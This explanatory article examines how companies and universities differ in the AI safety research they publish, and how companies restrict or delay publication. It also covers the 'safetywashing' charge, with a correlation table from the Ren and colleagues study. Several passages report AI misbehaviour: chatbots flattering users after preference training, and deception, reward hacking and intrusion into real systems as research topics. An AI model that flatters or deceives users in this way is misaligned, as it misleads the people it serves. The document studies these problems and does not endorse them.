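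Citations measure attention, and companies attract attention for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Millions of people use their models, so a paper on how one of them works will interest many researchers. Companies can also publish only their strongest results, which raises their average citation count, whereas a doctoral student usually has to publish whatever the project produced. Researchers also cite papers they disagree with, and a high count doesn't show whether a method made any model safer or who had the original idea. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish a concept that companies then refine.

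A single paper can also change the ranking. The data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the study combined. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700.

### Risks in the laboratory and in use

Strauss and colleagues are more concerned about what companies study than about how often others cite them. They found that corporate safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release. Research on bias, which matters when a model helps choose job applicants or patients, now comes mainly from universities.

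Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers had titles or abstracts containing words linked to any of eight areas of risk in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive or flattering behaviour. Universities therefore neglect these areas almost as much as companies do.

The companies and universities differ more in which areas they study than in how much they publish. The companies published about 9 papers on medical uses and 8 on misinformation, while the universities published 53 on each. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the companies published 24 and the universities 28. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about twice as much as the universities on accuracy and less than half as much on medicine or misinformation. This is what we would expect from the usefulness incentive, because customers notice when a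 chatbot invents a fact, whereas the harm from misinformation mostly falls on other people.

The claim that companies focus on risks before release depends partly on how the researchers defined their categories. They named one category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and put deception and reward hacking in it, although a model can also deceive people after its release. They also excluded system cards, where Anthropic reports much of its safety testing. A keyword search will also miss a paper on medical advice if its abstract doesn't use the search terms.

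The data end in March 2025, and companies have since published more about models in use. Google described the probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, and Anthropic examined how Claude models broke into real systems. Neither covers slower harms, such as a chatbot making a lonely user dependent on it. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or relationships between users and chatbots.

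University researchers find it hard to fill this gap, because companies hold the records of how people use their products and have little reason to share them. A log that reveals a harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. Approved academics would see limited samples with personal details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they need. Companies that shared data in good faith would have some legal protection, as US banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

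Access to records of real conversations would help with questions that researchers can't answer using NDIF or an open-weight model. A university can study how Llama represents flattery, but it needs those records to find out whether flattery changes what users believe over six months.

### Who decides what companies publish

A company can also withhold research its own staff have finished. In 2025 seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had made publishing harder through stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, papers that Google considers strategic now have to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*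 adds that the company blocks some papers entirely.

Google has an obvious commercial reason to delay publication by six months, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, including those of Google's competitors. According to Xataka On, one current researcher can't imagine the lab publishing that paper today.

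Competition is a weaker excuse for withholding some of the other research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, Google held back work showing weaker performance by its own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper on a competitor's weaknesses need not reveal any of Google's secrets. These accounts all come from the same anonymous interviews, so it is hard to know how common such decisions were.

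Google DeepMind has continued to publish safety research despite the restrictions. It released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and disclosed its embarrassing mistake with the training penalty in October 2026. Delaney and colleagues had suggested that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. It helps competitors less directly than a better training method would, and it is of little use to attackers. But the public sees only what passed the review, so published papers can't show that Google treats safety research leniently.

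Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that secrecy and the lab's shift towards products contributed. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where no company was vetting papers, so some of the decline must have other causes.

Meta made a similar change, requiring its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, to submit its work to an additional review before publishing, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. heise's *FAIR* reports that the lab's scientists were to spend more time on products, partly because other companies could benefit from what they published. Meta denied that it had prevented anyone from publishing. Yann LeCun, the company's best-known AI researcher, considered resigning over the new publication rules and the appointment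 of another chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

Companies have been slow to publish safety reports they had promised. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and vague. Even a thorough report is a problem if it is late, because people are already using the model by then.

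Employment contracts can restrict what researchers say even after they leave. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff in London wanted changes to clauses that stop them from criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes their growing frustration. *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) reports that dozens had discussed the contracts on an internal platform. Google replied that in new contracts the clause ends when the job does. It also said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but the older contracts still contain it. Researchers with those contracts therefore depend on Google keeping to that policy. OpenAI's exit agreements had a similar effect in 2024.

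A safety team's place within a company also affects its independence. In August 2026 Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access to the researchers' work and some of its independence. OpenAI, by contrast, had just put its safety teams under the head of research. A safety team can lose independence by being too far from the models to know what is happening, or by reporting to the person responsible for releasing them.

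University researchers who study open models don't need a company's permission to publish. They may still hesitate to criticise a company that funds them or might hire them, but they can decide for themselves whether to take that risk.

### The charge of safetywashing

Critics also describe some of the research that companies do publish as "safetywashing", meaning that it presents improvements in a model's general ability as progress in safety. For example, a larger model answers more questions correctly, so its developer can report that the model has become more truthful without having done any safety research.

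In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely common safety tests track general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one number, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ability scores.

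Next, they ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If no models tie, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose the two rankings of five models agree except that the top two models swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so

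$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

A correlation of 1, or 100%, means the safety test ranks the models exactly as the ability tests do. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
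|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
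| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The top five tests are about as closely related to general ability as the ability tests are to each other, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The last two are much harder to use for safetywashing because larger models tended to do worse on them.

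In one example of misleading use, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although that part correlated 76.8% with ability. The test's creators had included it as an ordinary question-answering exercise to compare with the part that measures bias.

These results raise the most doubt about research on human feedback, the largest subject in the companies' safety papers. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences, and people prefer capable assistants. Ren and colleagues conclude that standard alignment tests largely measure ability and that companies can score well on them without making models safer.

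But they studied tests, and a test that misleads when used to compare different models can still be informative about a single model. They acknowledge this for the Brier score, which combines accuracy with how well a model judges its own confidence. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, yet it can show whether a new technique improves one model's calibration. Similarly, greater general ability can't explain Goodfire's reduction in hallucinations, because Goodfire started and ended with the same Gemma model, which did not become more capable.

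The researchers also point out that a low correlation does not prove that a test is good. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship could be different for newer ones. The study's method largely cannot be applied to mechanistic interpretability, because a circuit diagram has no score to compare with general ability.

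### Does useful safety research count?

The main reply to the charge is that developers are most likely to adopt safety research that also improves their products, as with RLHF and the probes in Gemini. OpenAI's sparse models, by contrast, cost too much for commercial use. Low cost and practical benefits are advantages because a safety method protects people only if developers use it.

Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety research and work that makes models more capable. A method that a company had commercial reasons to develop may therefore still be useful, but it is weaker evidence of the company's commitment to safety, because the company would probably have developed it anyway.

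The reply works less well when usefulness and safety conflict. Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on those preferences can improve a chatbot, make it more popular and reduce offensive answers, while also making it less honest and more inclined to flatter its users. A developer that reported only user preferences would miss the decline in honesty.

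Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with general ability. Developers could also compare one fixed model with and without the new safety method, to rule out a larger model as the cause of any improvement. These checks require few resources, but they do not help with research that has no commercial benefit. Outside funding is still likely to matter most for work on how AI systems from different companies might interact, or on harms to people who are not customers.
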